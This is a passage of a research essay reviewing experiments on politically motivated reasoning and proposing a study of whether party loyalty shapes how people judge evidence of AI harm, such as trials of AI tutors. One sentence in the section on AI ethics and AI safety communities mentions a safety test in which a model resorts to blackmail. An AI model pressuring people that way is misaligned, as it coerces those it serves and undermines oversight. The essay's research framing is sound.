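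In a 2019 paper on climate change, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath pointed out that people who only want to be accurate can still disagree about which evidence is credible, so different reactions to evidence don't by themselves show that people are protecting a conclusion.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) apply the objection to two common experimental designs. In "outcome switching", researchers describe the same study as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as Lord and colleagues did with the death penalty. In "party cues", they attribute the same policy or information to one party or the other. Both designs are meant to change only whether people want to accept the material. But switching the outcome also changes whether the result is surprising, and switching the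 party changes what people can infer about the policy, so these changes could also explain a difference in ratings.

The objection is weaker against the gun control experiment, because its table had one correct reading whatever a person believed about guns. Different expectations could still explain why Democrats and Republicans made different mistakes, if people check a result more carefully when it surprises them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that politics affects how people read data than that group loyalty causes the effect.

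### What 51 experiments found, and whether it was bias

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with a total of 18,815 American participants. Researchers asked liberals and conservatives to evaluate nearly identical material that either suited their politics or didn't. Participants tended to rate the material more favorably when it suited their politics. The average correlation was 0.245, with a margin of error of about 0.04, which is equivalent to a difference in ratings of about half a standard deviation.

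Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. When Ditto and colleagues compared the two groups within each study, the average difference was 0.009, indistinguishable from zero. This counts against the theory that conservatives are especially resistant to unwelcome information, at least for this kind of judgment.

Individual studies ranged from almost no bias to a correlation of 0.70, and the statistical model implies the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from near zero to 0.49. The nine unpublished studies averaged 0.139, compared with 0.266 for the published ones, so journals may have favoured striking results. Ditto and colleagues' other checks found no sign of this.

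Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that these experiments don't measure bias, because it is rational to judge new information by what one already believes. *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) responded that the analysis had deliberately excluded the studies most open to this objection. Those studies asked only for people's opinion on the issue after they read the evidence, and prior beliefs should affect that opinion. The remaining studies asked people to judge the quality of the evidence itself, which should be closer to the likelihood ratio.

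That helps, but a fair reader's rating of a study can also depend on prior belief. Suppose Nora and Sam both think there is a 62.5 percent chance that the study of AI tutors is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. These figures again give a likelihood ratio of 3:

(0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5) ÷ (0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.5) = 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3

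The reported harm raises Nora's estimate that the tutors are harmful to 92 percent and Sam's to 43, as before. It should also change their opinions of the study. Nora expected the tutors to be harmful, and sound studies usually get the right answer, so Nora's estimate that the study is sound should rise to 71 percent. By the same reasoning, Sam's should fall to 46 percent. If a psychologist asked them to rate the study's quality, their answers would look like biased assimilation, even though they started with the same opinion of the study and gave it the same weight.

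Sam should not use the reduced figure of 46 percent to work out a new likelihood ratio, because that would count the same disagreement twice. The ratio would be 2.2 instead of 3, and Sam would end at 35 percent instead of 43. People probably make this mistake often, but we can't tell from a rating of quality whether someone has made it.

Some of the experiments are much harder to explain by different starting beliefs. In one that Ditto cites, people were more willing to count an ambiguous mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it was for their own candidate. In another, people thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it. Believing that one's own side has better people gives little reason to read a ballot mark differently. Ditto concedes that studies of party endorsements are easier to explain by starting beliefs, since it is sensible to consult a trusted party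 about an unfamiliar policy. But dropping the studies that varied the source would barely change the result, since those 27 studies averaged 0.251 and the 24 that varied the content averaged 0.236.

Ditto also showed examples of such findings to 401 Americans online, and more than 90 percent considered each one evidence of bias. This shows that people recognise the pattern as unfair, but ordinary opinion doesn't determine which judgments are rational.

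### Whether loyalty decides whom people trust

Kahan replies that Bayes' rule specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. Someone certain that humans aren't warming the climate could decide that the National Academy of Sciences must lack expertise because it says they are, and then give its report a ratio of 1. The formula allows this, but a person who always reasons this way will never discover a mistake. Kahan therefore says that people who want the truth must weigh evidence by standards independent of what they already believe.

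This is a good argument against dismissing evidence just because it is unwelcome. It doesn't apply to Nora and Sam, who both changed their minds by the right amount even though they came to rate the study differently. *Key Insight* also accepts that people who partly rely on their prior beliefs to judge evidence will eventually reach the truth, but more slowly.

Kahan also argues that prior beliefs may come from the group. If Sam's friends all think AI is harmless, their influence could explain both Sam's initial 20 percent and Sam's low opinion of the campaign group. Sam would then be calculating correctly from numbers that were shaped by group loyalty. An experimenter who adjusted for prior beliefs and trust would remove part of the effect of identity and so underestimate it.

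Whether this makes Sam irrational is partly a philosophical question. Relying on one's group is usually sensible, as the Zika paper argued, but there is something troubling about a belief that depends on which friends a person happens to have. A Democrat who accepts climate science only because other Democrats do has a true belief, but would have rejected the science if their group had. So being right doesn't prove that someone reasoned well, whether or not they worry about AI.

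One can object that nearly every belief depends on circumstances. People accept that germs cause disease partly because of when and where they were born, and we don't think less of them for it. Bias seems to depend on whether a person's trust in a source would respond to the source's record. If Sam would trust the campaign group after learning that its past reports had been accurate, Sam's distrust is an ordinary belief that evidence can correct. Loyalty is a better explanation if Sam would distrust the group whatever its record.

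Researchers have tried to separate bias from different starting beliefs by changing what a conclusion means for a group. Kahan reports an experiment in which some participants learned about geoengineering, or using technology to counteract global warming, before judging evidence about climate change. People who favoured free markets then found the evidence stronger, presumably because accepting it no longer implied restrictions on business. People who distrusted markets found it less convincing than when they had read about the need for stricter limits on emissions. Earlier beliefs about the climate can't explain these differences, since learning about geoengineering provides no evidence about whether the planet is warming.

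The experiment might have changed whom participants trusted, though. A supporter of free markets who suspects climate scientists of wanting to regulate business has less reason to suspect them when they propose a technological fix. The experiment is good evidence that people's reactions to a finding depend on what it would lead to, but it doesn't fully separate the effects of loyalty from those of trust.

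Kahan also cites the nanotechnology study because most participants had no opinion on the subject to bias them. But they did have opinions about industry and new technology in general. Someone who thought earlier technologies had been dangerous could reasonably expect the same of this one.

A more direct test would show every participant the same record of an invented research group's past findings, 16 right and four wrong. If the group's errors ran equally in both directions, everyone should give its next finding a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). The researchers would then tell half the participants that the group's staff belonged to their own party, and tell the other half that the staff belonged to the opposing party. They would also vary whether the new finding was welcome. A fair reader might still suspect opponents of slanting their results, but should then find them especially convincing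 when they report something that hurts their own cause. Someone protecting a group would accept or reject the finding based on whom it helped, regardless of the record.

### Experiments designed around the objection

Little and Nunnari describe a method the economist Michael Thaler found for making prior beliefs irrelevant. Participants gave a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was above it, or that it was below it, and judged whether the message was true. Since they considered the two possibilities equally likely, they had no reason to trust one message more than the other, but they tended to trust the message that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

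This is some of the best evidence that wishes affect judgment, because different starting beliefs can't explain it. But it depends on people giving an honest and accurate midpoint. Little and Nunnari also point out that real political information rarely takes this form. And people may want to believe something for reasons unrelated to any group.

Little and Nunnari designed a test that uses more realistic information. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the order in which two pieces of evidence arrive makes no difference:

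old odds × first ratio × second ratio = old odds × second ratio × first ratio

If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, it should matter whether they learn their party's position before or after reading. Little and Nunnari told participants about real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They randomly varied which party's endorsements people saw, and whether people saw them before or after the arguments. Endorsements from a person's own party influenced their intended vote more than twice as much as an argument in favour did. People also found arguments more persuasive when the arguments matched their earlier views. But it made no difference whether the endorsements came before or after the arguments, so there was no sign that loyalty had changed how people read them.

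In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and told participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Knowing which side they had to argue therefore seems to have biased how they read the information. This may be more of a problem for politicians and activists, who argue about politics constantly, than for most voters.

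The first result doesn't rule out identity-protective cognition on issues like climate change. Little and Nunnari chose propositions that hadn't become strongly partisan, and someone who kept supporting one after learning that their party opposed it wouldn't necessarily have lost friends. The experiment shows that a party label alone isn't enough to make people read arguments unfairly. AI may still be closer to these propositions than to climate change.

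### Whether the bias grows with numeracy

Other researchers have often found that politics affects how people read the gun control table, but they disagree about whether it affects more numerate people more. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successful replications:

- Kahan and Peters repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people in 2017.
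- Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people in 2018, and added issues such as health care and nuclear power.
- Khanna and Sood carried out three studies on gun regulation, also in 2018.
- Nurse and Grant used climate change as the topic with 504 Australians in 2019.

This record is less independent than it looks, because the original researchers ran the closest replication themselves.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people were generally biased, but more numerate people were no more biased than others. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. This suggests that numeracy can help people overcome bias if something prompts them to consider the alternative.

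However, the study had only 55 participants, almost all of them liberal, so it provides little evidence about whether the original result was right. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Kahan objected to calling the study a failed replication. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different word, and Gelman sided with Kahan on the wording. Sloman conceded that the sample was small and included few conservatives, but replied that each person had completed more tasks and that the results were too systematic to be noise.

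A larger study, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), is more damaging to Kahan's result. The researchers committed to their analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose whichever method gave the most interesting answer. They found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but didn't find good evidence that this tendency grew with numeracy in the way Kahan and colleagues had described.

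Connor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 746 participants, most of them British. They kept the numbers from the original table but relabelled it as a test of whether a stricter entry policy reduced radicalization among immigrants. Egalitarians and communitarians became less likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the stricter policy worked, while hierarchists and individualists became more likely to. Chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 3 or 4 times in 100. They found no sign that the effect was larger among more numerate participants.

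The study wasn't well suited to finding such a difference. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. Participants answered an average of 5.4 out of 7 numeracy questions correctly, so few had low scores to compare with the rest. They had also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which might have changed how they approached it. Still, the study extends the basic finding to another country and another issue.

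In 2022, Guay and Johnston published two experiments on abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage. The first used a table like Kahan's, and the second asked people to judge whether a study had a large enough sample and justified its causal claim. Guay and Johnston found bias among both liberals and conservatives, and little evidence that conservatives were more biased. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues reanalysed the data for *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2023). They found no errors in the code, and the conclusions hardly changed when they used different control variables, rescored the numeracy test or looked separately at people with consistent political views.

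Briggs and colleagues found mixed results on numeracy. In the first experiment, the effect increased with numeracy when they classified people by party or ideology, but not when they classified them by their position on the issue. A reanalysis can show that a result doesn't depend on the researchers' arbitrary choices, but it uses the same participants, so it can't show whether the result would appear again in a new sample.

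In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan points to evidence that people who score highest on tests of reflective thinking are the most divided over climate change and gun control. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind over bias* with 504 people in the United Kingdom, who rated 4,963 news messages between them. People favoured messages that suited their views, but any link between this tendency and reflective thinking was probably small. On political topics, reflective thinking was more likely to go with less bias than with more. Results for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were inconclusive.

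### Opposing groups usually move in the same direction

If people reacted to unwelcome evidence by becoming more convinced of the opposite, giving everyone the same information would make disagreements worse. Guess and Coppock looked for this reaction, known as backlash, in three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found no evidence of it. Coppock later collected many such experiments in the 2023 book *Persuasion in Parallel*. People on both sides usually move a little toward the evidence and remain about as far apart as before.

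In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) found much the same. They had previously disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or no particular group resisted evidence most. They agreed on a test in advance and ran it on 6,181 Americans in two studies. Participants rated the accuracy of claims such as that the economy performs better under Democratic presidents, or that state economies perform better under Republican governors. They then read supporting evidence and rated the claims again.

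Depending on the claim, between 54 and 68 percent of participants moved toward the evidence and between 11 and 25 percent moved away from it. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points and conservatives 17.7, on a scale that allowed changes of up to 100 points in either direction. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views moved less in both studies, but this difference was also very small.

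Bowes and colleagues chose universities and other sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally, so the result shows how people respond when they have little political reason to distrust the source, though people often have such a reason outside an experiment. The study also had no comparison group that rated the claims twice without seeing evidence, so some people may have raised their ratings because they could tell what the researchers expected.

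Tappin and colleagues tested whether party leaders could block this kind of persuasion. They gave about 4,500 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well whether or not people were told that their leader disagreed. People seem to have treated the leader's position as additional information rather than as a reason to dismiss the evidence.

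*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which party cues had less influence when people also had information about the policy. Getting people to think harder didn't reduce that influence. This fits the view that people rely on their party partly because they lack information, but they could also be following their party out of loyalty until they learn something that matters more to them.

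People can move in the same direction and still be biased. If Sam applied a ratio of 1.5 to a study that deserved 3, Sam would still go from 20 percent to 27, moving in the same direction as Nora but giving the evidence too little weight. These experiments are strong evidence against backlash and against the idea that partisans can't learn from unwelcome facts, but weaker evidence against a moderate bias, which would only make people change their beliefs more slowly.

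The setting may also affect how partisans respond to evidence. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports experiments on the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law. The experiments tested whether a polarizing issue is enough to make partisans resist information, and whether ambiguous evidence makes resisting easier. Evidence could change partisans' minds, but less so in a hostile setting. People may therefore be more open to evidence when answering a neutral survey question than in the middle of a political fight.

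### Which findings hold up

People judge the same material more favourably when it suits their politics. Dozens of experiments have found this, in several countries and with tasks that have a correct answer. Liberals and conservatives in the United States do it to about the same degree. It is also well established that most people shift their views toward evidence they dislike, and that shifts away from it are rare.

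Kahan's best-known claim, that bias grows with numeracy, has weaker support. Some replications support it, but the preregistered 2021 study and the work in Britain don't, and the effect probably depends on the issue and the sample. It is much clearer that numeracy doesn't eliminate the bias.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the bias comes from protecting a group. Thaler's test makes it hard to believe that prior beliefs explain everything, and the ballot and geoengineering experiments also suggest that they don't. But most studies can't separate loyalty from honest differences in expectation and trust, and Little and Nunnari found no effect of loyalty when they tested less partisan issues. So if Democrats and Republicans rate the same evidence differently, that doesn't show identity-protective cognition unless the researchers have also accounted for what people believed beforehand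 and whom they trusted.

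## Testing the effect on evidence about AI

No published experiment appears to have varied whether evidence of harm from AI is welcome or unwelcome to the reader's group. Researchers have tested parts of the question by reversing a finding about AI, changing who delivers it, or comparing how conservatives and liberals feel about the technology. But we don't yet know whether loyalty to a party, or to any other group, changes how people judge evidence of harm from AI.

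### Kahan's table with AI in it

The closest experiment comes from Germany. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) adapted the table from the skin cream and gun control experiment to compare AI with what it might replace. One version counted test drives with and without a technical failure that put lives at risk. It used Kahan's numbers, so self-driving cars were safer (84 percent of drives without a failure, compared with 75 percent for conventional cars), although both tempting shortcuts give the wrong answer. Another version swapped the labels, so that conventional cars were safer.

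Other tables compared AI with clerks at processing parking permits, and with psychiatric experts at predicting which prisoners would commit another serious crime. Some participants saw the same numbers with neutral labels, such as "Automobile A" and "Automobile B". In all, 1,692 adults judged the parking table and 2,464 judged the other two.

Hemesath and Tepe had measured beforehand how people felt about AI, including whether they found it exciting or sinister. On parking permits, people whose feelings strongly matched the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw neutral labels, and people whose feelings strongly conflicted with it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for cars were similar. On prisoners, an unwelcome answer made people less accurate, but a welcome one didn't make them more accurate. Feelings about AI made no difference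 when the labels were neutral, so the gaps weren't simply due to differences in arithmetic skill between people who liked AI and people who didn't.

This is good evidence that attitudes toward AI affect how people read data about its failures, but it provides little evidence about group loyalty. People can find AI sinister without belonging to a group that does. They may also expect AI to drive badly and check the numbers only when the table seems to contradict that expectation.

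Whether people wanted the government to regulate AI more strictly, the experiment's more political measure, had little effect on how they read the parking and car tables. On the prisoner table, people whose view of regulation conflicted with the correct answer were up to 15 points less accurate. Hemesath and Tepe measured that view with a single question because answers to their other questions about regulation barely correlated. They also found no substantial differences by political ideology, but warned that the samples were too small for a reliable comparison. They suggest that ideology has had little to do with Germans' views on AI regulation because political leaders rarely discussed the subject. American leaders now discuss it often, so the same experiment might turn out differently in the United States.

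### When conservatives were the wary ones

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five survey experiments with participants recruited online. In the first, 400 people rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI. With age, sex, income and education held constant, people who were one standard deviation more socially conservative were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI for medical diagnosis and 0.19 less comfortable with it for self-driving cars. On its own, conservatism explained between 1 and 4 percent of the variation in comfort.

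In the second study, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatives trusted it less than liberals did with serious tasks, such as diagnosing disease, but not with trivial ones, such as evaluating jokes. The difference on serious tasks was tiny, at 0.04 standard deviations. In the third, with 502 people, conservatives saw more risk than liberals in letting AI drive a car but not in letting it recommend music.

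Castelo and Ward explained this with the theory that conservatives are more sensitive to threats. If that were the main reason, conservatives should have remained more worried than liberals, but in American polls Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans. The reversal fits better with another explanation that Castelo and Ward couldn't rule out, that conservatives distrusted AI because they disliked the liberal companies that made it. The comparison with polls is rough, though, because the participants weren't a representative sample and social conservatism isn't the same as party affiliation.

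The last two experiments tested moral reframing, basing an argument on values the audience already holds. Castelo and Ward gave each of 400 Americans one of two arguments for using AI in healthcare. One was that AI would mean fewer infected and diseased people, which appealed to purity, a value that earlier research associates with conservatives. The other was that AI would make access to care more equal, which appealed to fairness. Conservatives' average support was 6.76 after the purity argument and 6.51 after the fairness argument. With only 54 conservatives, that difference could easily be due to chance. Liberals' average support was 7.07 after the purity argument and 7.90 after the fairness argument.

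The final experiment recruited 200 conservatives and added tradition and patriotism to the conservative argument. The additions made no difference. Support averaged 6.23 for the conservative version and 6.26 for the liberal one. If conservatives had been wary of AI because they associated it with liberals, we might expect an argument based on their own values to reassure them. But the argument came from university researchers in an online survey, and Castelo and Ward suggest that a trusted conservative might have been more persuasive.

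### Changing the content or the source

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) varied what people read about AI and the source it was attributed to. They divided 2,142 Americans into five groups of about 430. Two groups read that AI could greatly reduce energy use and carbon emissions in buildings, and two read that AI could come to use as much electricity as a whole country. In each pair, one text cited a scientific study and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

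| What people read | Change in rating, compared with people who read nothing |
| --- | --- |
| Benefits, from a scientist | +20.4 |
| Benefits, from a journalist | +20.7 |
| Harms, from a scientist | −28.4 |
| Harms, from a journalist | −30.4 |

The content had a large effect on people's views, while the messenger had almost none. Reading about environmental harms also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by about 10 points on the same kind of scale, but it raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5 points.

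A scientist and a journalist don't represent opposing groups, so this result doesn't mean that people ignore whose side a source is on. Brodeur and colleagues didn't report results by party or ideology, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Republicans gave the warning less weight than Democrats did. They had planned to compare people who trusted scientists or the news media to different degrees, but left that for later work. The two texts also differed in subject as well as conclusion, since one was about buildings and the other about AI in general.

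Ideology does appear in a larger study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy took part. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

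The statements mostly influenced people who initially held the opposite view. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demands for intervention only among pessimists. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by political ideology. That counts against strong resistance to unwelcome claims about AI, at least in 2024. But the fictitious politician had no party, so participants could agree with the statement without siding with a political opponent. The effects on policy preferences had also disappeared when 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later.

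In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had warned people that it was biased against their party. A similar warning might make a report about AI harm less persuasive, but this wouldn't necessarily show motivated reasoning, since it is sensible to discount a source you have been told is biased.

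### Trials that haven't reported yet

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes a trial registered at Villanova University that tries to change which identity people have in mind. Participants first state what they expect from AI. Some then identify with an economic group and reflect on experiences related to it, others do the same for a cultural group, and the rest do neither. Everyone then gives opinions on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI.

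Because the reflection is randomly assigned, the trial can show whether thinking about an identity changes what people want done about AI. Participants receive no evidence, so the trial can't show whether identity changes how they judge it. The registry lists the trial as "in development" and gives no results, although the trial was due to end on November 1, 2026.

The trial is also small for its purpose. Suppose Wang wants to know whether reflection affects one identity group more than another. This requires comparing two differences, so there are four sets of people. If each set has *n* people, the smallest effect the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is about:

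2.8 × √(4 ÷ *n*)

With 600 participants, each arm has 200 people, about 100 from each identity group, and the study could reliably detect a difference in effect between the groups of 0.56 standard deviations or more. With 800 participants, the threshold is 0.49. Both figures match the registry's. Ditto and colleagues found an average bias of half a standard deviation across 51 experiments, most of them on disputes where people already knew their side. A few minutes of reflection will probably have a smaller effect than that, so a null result would be weak evidence that reflection makes no difference.

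In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a Cornell University trial of 1,500 people, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economics lesson. The trial has no identity component, but it could show whether an explanation changes opinions, and researchers could look for differences by party afterwards if they recorded participants' party. The registry gives no results for this trial either.

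### Groups other than parties

Most participants in these studies are from the general public, but people who work on AI may have some of the strongest loyalties concerning it. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, describes a conflict between two overlapping communities known as AI ethics and AI safety. The conflict became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems. Some researchers on the ethics side objected that the letter concentrated on speculative dangers and neglected harm the industry was already causing.

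People in AI ethics and people in AI safety both worry about AI, so a poll that asked only how worried they were might not tell them apart. They could still judge the same evidence of harm differently. Someone in AI ethics might dismiss as science fiction a safety test in which a model resorts to blackmail, while someone in AI safety might accept a study of biased hiring software but consider it unimportant. The second response is about priorities and needn't involve misreading the evidence.

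Bristow and colleagues argue that the division is partly false, because the communities have much in common and opinions about AI are too varied to fit two camps. They add that people may keep quiet about agreeing with the other side because they think nobody else in their own community does. They extend the argument to the division between accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and people who favour caution. They rely largely on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and they don't test whether anyone in these groups misreads evidence.

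Testing whether group identity affects how specialists judge evidence about AI would be difficult. Specialists have usually read the earlier research, which gives them good reasons to disagree about a new finding, and there are fewer of them to recruit. A study could show AI researchers the same safety test and randomly attribute it to a team known for ethics or a team known for safety. The teams would need equally good records, because otherwise a preference for one could be a judgment about competence.

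### Separating loyalty from material interest

Workers and regular users of AI can also form groups, but they have a personal stake as well. An illustrator who loses commissions to image generators has a material interest in restricting them, whatever other illustrators think. An illustrator who hasn't lost any commissions might instead dismiss evidence that the generators are harmless out of loyalty, because colleagues would resent anyone who accepted it. Either motive can bias how people judge evidence, but only loyalty makes the bias identity-protective cognition.

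If material interest is responsible, people with the same risk of losing work should react alike, whatever group they belong to. Loyalty would instead lead members of a group to react alike, including those with nothing at stake. To distinguish the two motives, researchers need to measure each person's risk of losing work to AI as well as their group.

Some evidence suggests that people think beyond their own jobs. The statements that Battiston and colleagues used changed what people wanted politicians to do but not how likely they thought they were to lose their own job. Personal exposure still mattered, since the statements increased polarization in the choice between optimistic and pessimistic petitions among people whose work was highly exposed to AI, while reducing it in the sample as a whole. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment in which workers watched a language model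 perform the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Watching this affected their support for regulating AI and taxing automation but not for ordinary redistribution.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey, reported in *AI Topline*, 45 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs. Members of both parties pay for electricity and water, so material interest is unlikely to explain the whole difference, although prices vary by region.

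*An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Shan and Yang, 2026) describes a registered experiment that would measure loyalty by how much participants give up in earnings to favor a worker. Participants act as employers who divide tasks between two workers. One is always a human from the participant's own party, and the other is a human or an AI model from either party. The "Democrat" and "Republican" models are those that an earlier study rated as leaning furthest toward each party. Each pairing lasts 22 rounds, and the amount each worker earns for the employer varies between rounds.

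An employer who cares only about money will give tasks to whichever worker brings in more. If a Democrat favors a Democratic human over an equally profitable Republican human, and continues to do so as the Republican becomes more profitable, the earnings given up show how much that person values loyalty. Chen and colleagues can test whether loyalty extends to machines by comparing how many tasks the Democrat gives each AI model when it is paired with a Democratic human at the same rates. A second study groups people by whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, a preference unrelated to politics or livelihood. Each study plans to recruit 300 people, and the registry gives no results. The method could separate loyalty from payoff in decisions about using AI, but like Wang's trial, it gives people no evidence of harm to judge.

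### Designing the missing experiment

The missing experiment needs a subject on which the evidence really is mixed. AI tutors are a good choice, because three randomized trials reported in 2026 point in different directions:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026).
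- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, the learning website Khan Academy produced small gains with an AI tutor, much like its gains without one. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), who report this in *One Click Away*, found that students seldom used the tutor.
- At an American university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, as Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* by comparing sections of the same course.

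A fair reader could object to any of these trials. Schools in Sierra Leone differ from American ones, a tutor that students ignore can't do much good or harm, and university grades aren't a standardized test. These objections make the trials useful for detecting bias, because a fair reader will raise the same ones whichever party welcomes the result.

The real trials can't provide an outcome switch, since their results are fixed and their methods differ. Researchers would need to start with an invented trial whose result they can reverse, and tell participants afterwards that it was invented. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would go through these steps:

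1. They state how likely they think it is that AI tutors harm learning.
2. They read about the research group that ran the trial, including its record of 16 correct findings out of 20. They then estimate how often the group would report harm if a tutor really was harmful, and how often if it wasn't, which gives their own likelihood ratio for a report of harm before they know the result.
3. They read the report. A random half learn that the tutor lowered grades, and the other half that it raised them by the same amount.
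4. They state again how likely it is that AI tutors harm learning, and rate how well the researchers conducted the trial.

The researchers would also show each participant a short news item in which politicians from one party, chosen at random, call for limits on AI tutors. Both parties have members who want to protect children from AI, so it should be possible to quote real politicians. Democrats would welcome a report of harm if Democratic politicians want limits and dislike it if Republican politicians do. Because the party is chosen at random, people in the two conditions will start with the same beliefs on average.

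The news item creates a difficulty that Tappin and colleagues identified, which is that people may reasonably treat their party's position as information. The order test that Little and Nunnari developed can deal with this. Half the participants would read the news item before step 2, and the other half after the report but before step 4. Suppose Dana, a Democrat, thinks there is a 40 percent chance that AI tutors do harm, or odds of 2 to 3. Dana gives the report of harm a likelihood ratio of 3. Learning that Republicans want limits makes Dana slightly less inclined to believe in the harm, with a ratio of 2/3. In either order, the calculation is:

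2/3 × 2/3 × 3 = 4/3, or about 57 percent

If Dana instead reads the news item first and, out of loyalty, gives the report a ratio of only 1.5, the result is:

2/3 × 2/3 × 1.5 = 2/3, or 40 percent

The 17-point difference between the two orders can't come from Dana's starting belief or from what the party's position reveals about tutors. But someone who reads the news item last could still go back and dismiss the report, in which case the test would underestimate the effect of loyalty.

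For a neutral control topic, another group would see the news item about AI tutors and then read the same report with a printed workbook in place of the AI tutor. The news item has no bearing on whether workbooks help, so it shouldn't affect how they judge the report. If it does, it is changing people's answers in some way unrelated to evidence about AI.

Researchers should also ask what participants think most members of each party believe about AI tutors, and whether their friends would think less of them for disagreeing. People can badly misjudge the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats underestimated Republicans' interest in environmentally friendly products by 1.49 standard deviations, while 252 Republicans misjudged Democrats' interest by only 0.24. Someone who doesn't notice the news item, or doesn't believe it, may keep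 defending a position their party doesn't hold.

### How many people it would need

The experiment should be able to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. This is smaller than the average in the unpublished studies that Ditto and colleagues collected, which was equivalent to about 0.28. The order test compares two differences, as Wang's trial does, so the same formula applies:

2.8 × √(4 ÷ 784) = 0.2

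Each of the four sets therefore needs 784 people, or 3,136 for all four. The workbook group requires only a simple comparison, which takes another 784 people and brings the total to 3,920. Brodeur and colleagues allowed for excluding up to 15 percent of respondents for inattention and similar reasons. With the same allowance, the researchers would need to recruit about 4,600 people.

A smaller sample can be enough if each person makes several judgments. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) calculated that 340 people would give a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 in an experiment on news articles. But in the tutor experiment, a person can learn the parties' positions for the first time only once, so researchers can't repeat the order test on the same participant with more reports about tutors.

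### Which results would count as bias

Researchers should commit to how they will interpret the results before they see the data. The main measure is how far people's beliefs move toward the report's conclusion, in log odds so that people with different starting points can be compared. "Gap" in the table is how much further people move when the report suits their party than when it goes against it.

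| Result | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The gap is larger when people read the news item first, and the workbook group has none | Loyalty changes how people read evidence about AI |
| The gap is the same in both orders | People use their party's position as information |
| Democrats and Republicans react differently, but only as much as their starting beliefs and trust predict | They disagree for ordinary reasons |
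| Quality ratings depend on the news item, but beliefs don't | People criticize unwelcome evidence but still learn from it |
| There is no gap in either order | Any effect of loyalty on this subject is probably small |

A difference in quality ratings would suggest bias only if it were larger than the readers' starting beliefs predict. As the example of Nora and Sam showed, two fair readers who start at 80 and 20 percent can end up 25 points apart on whether a study is sound.

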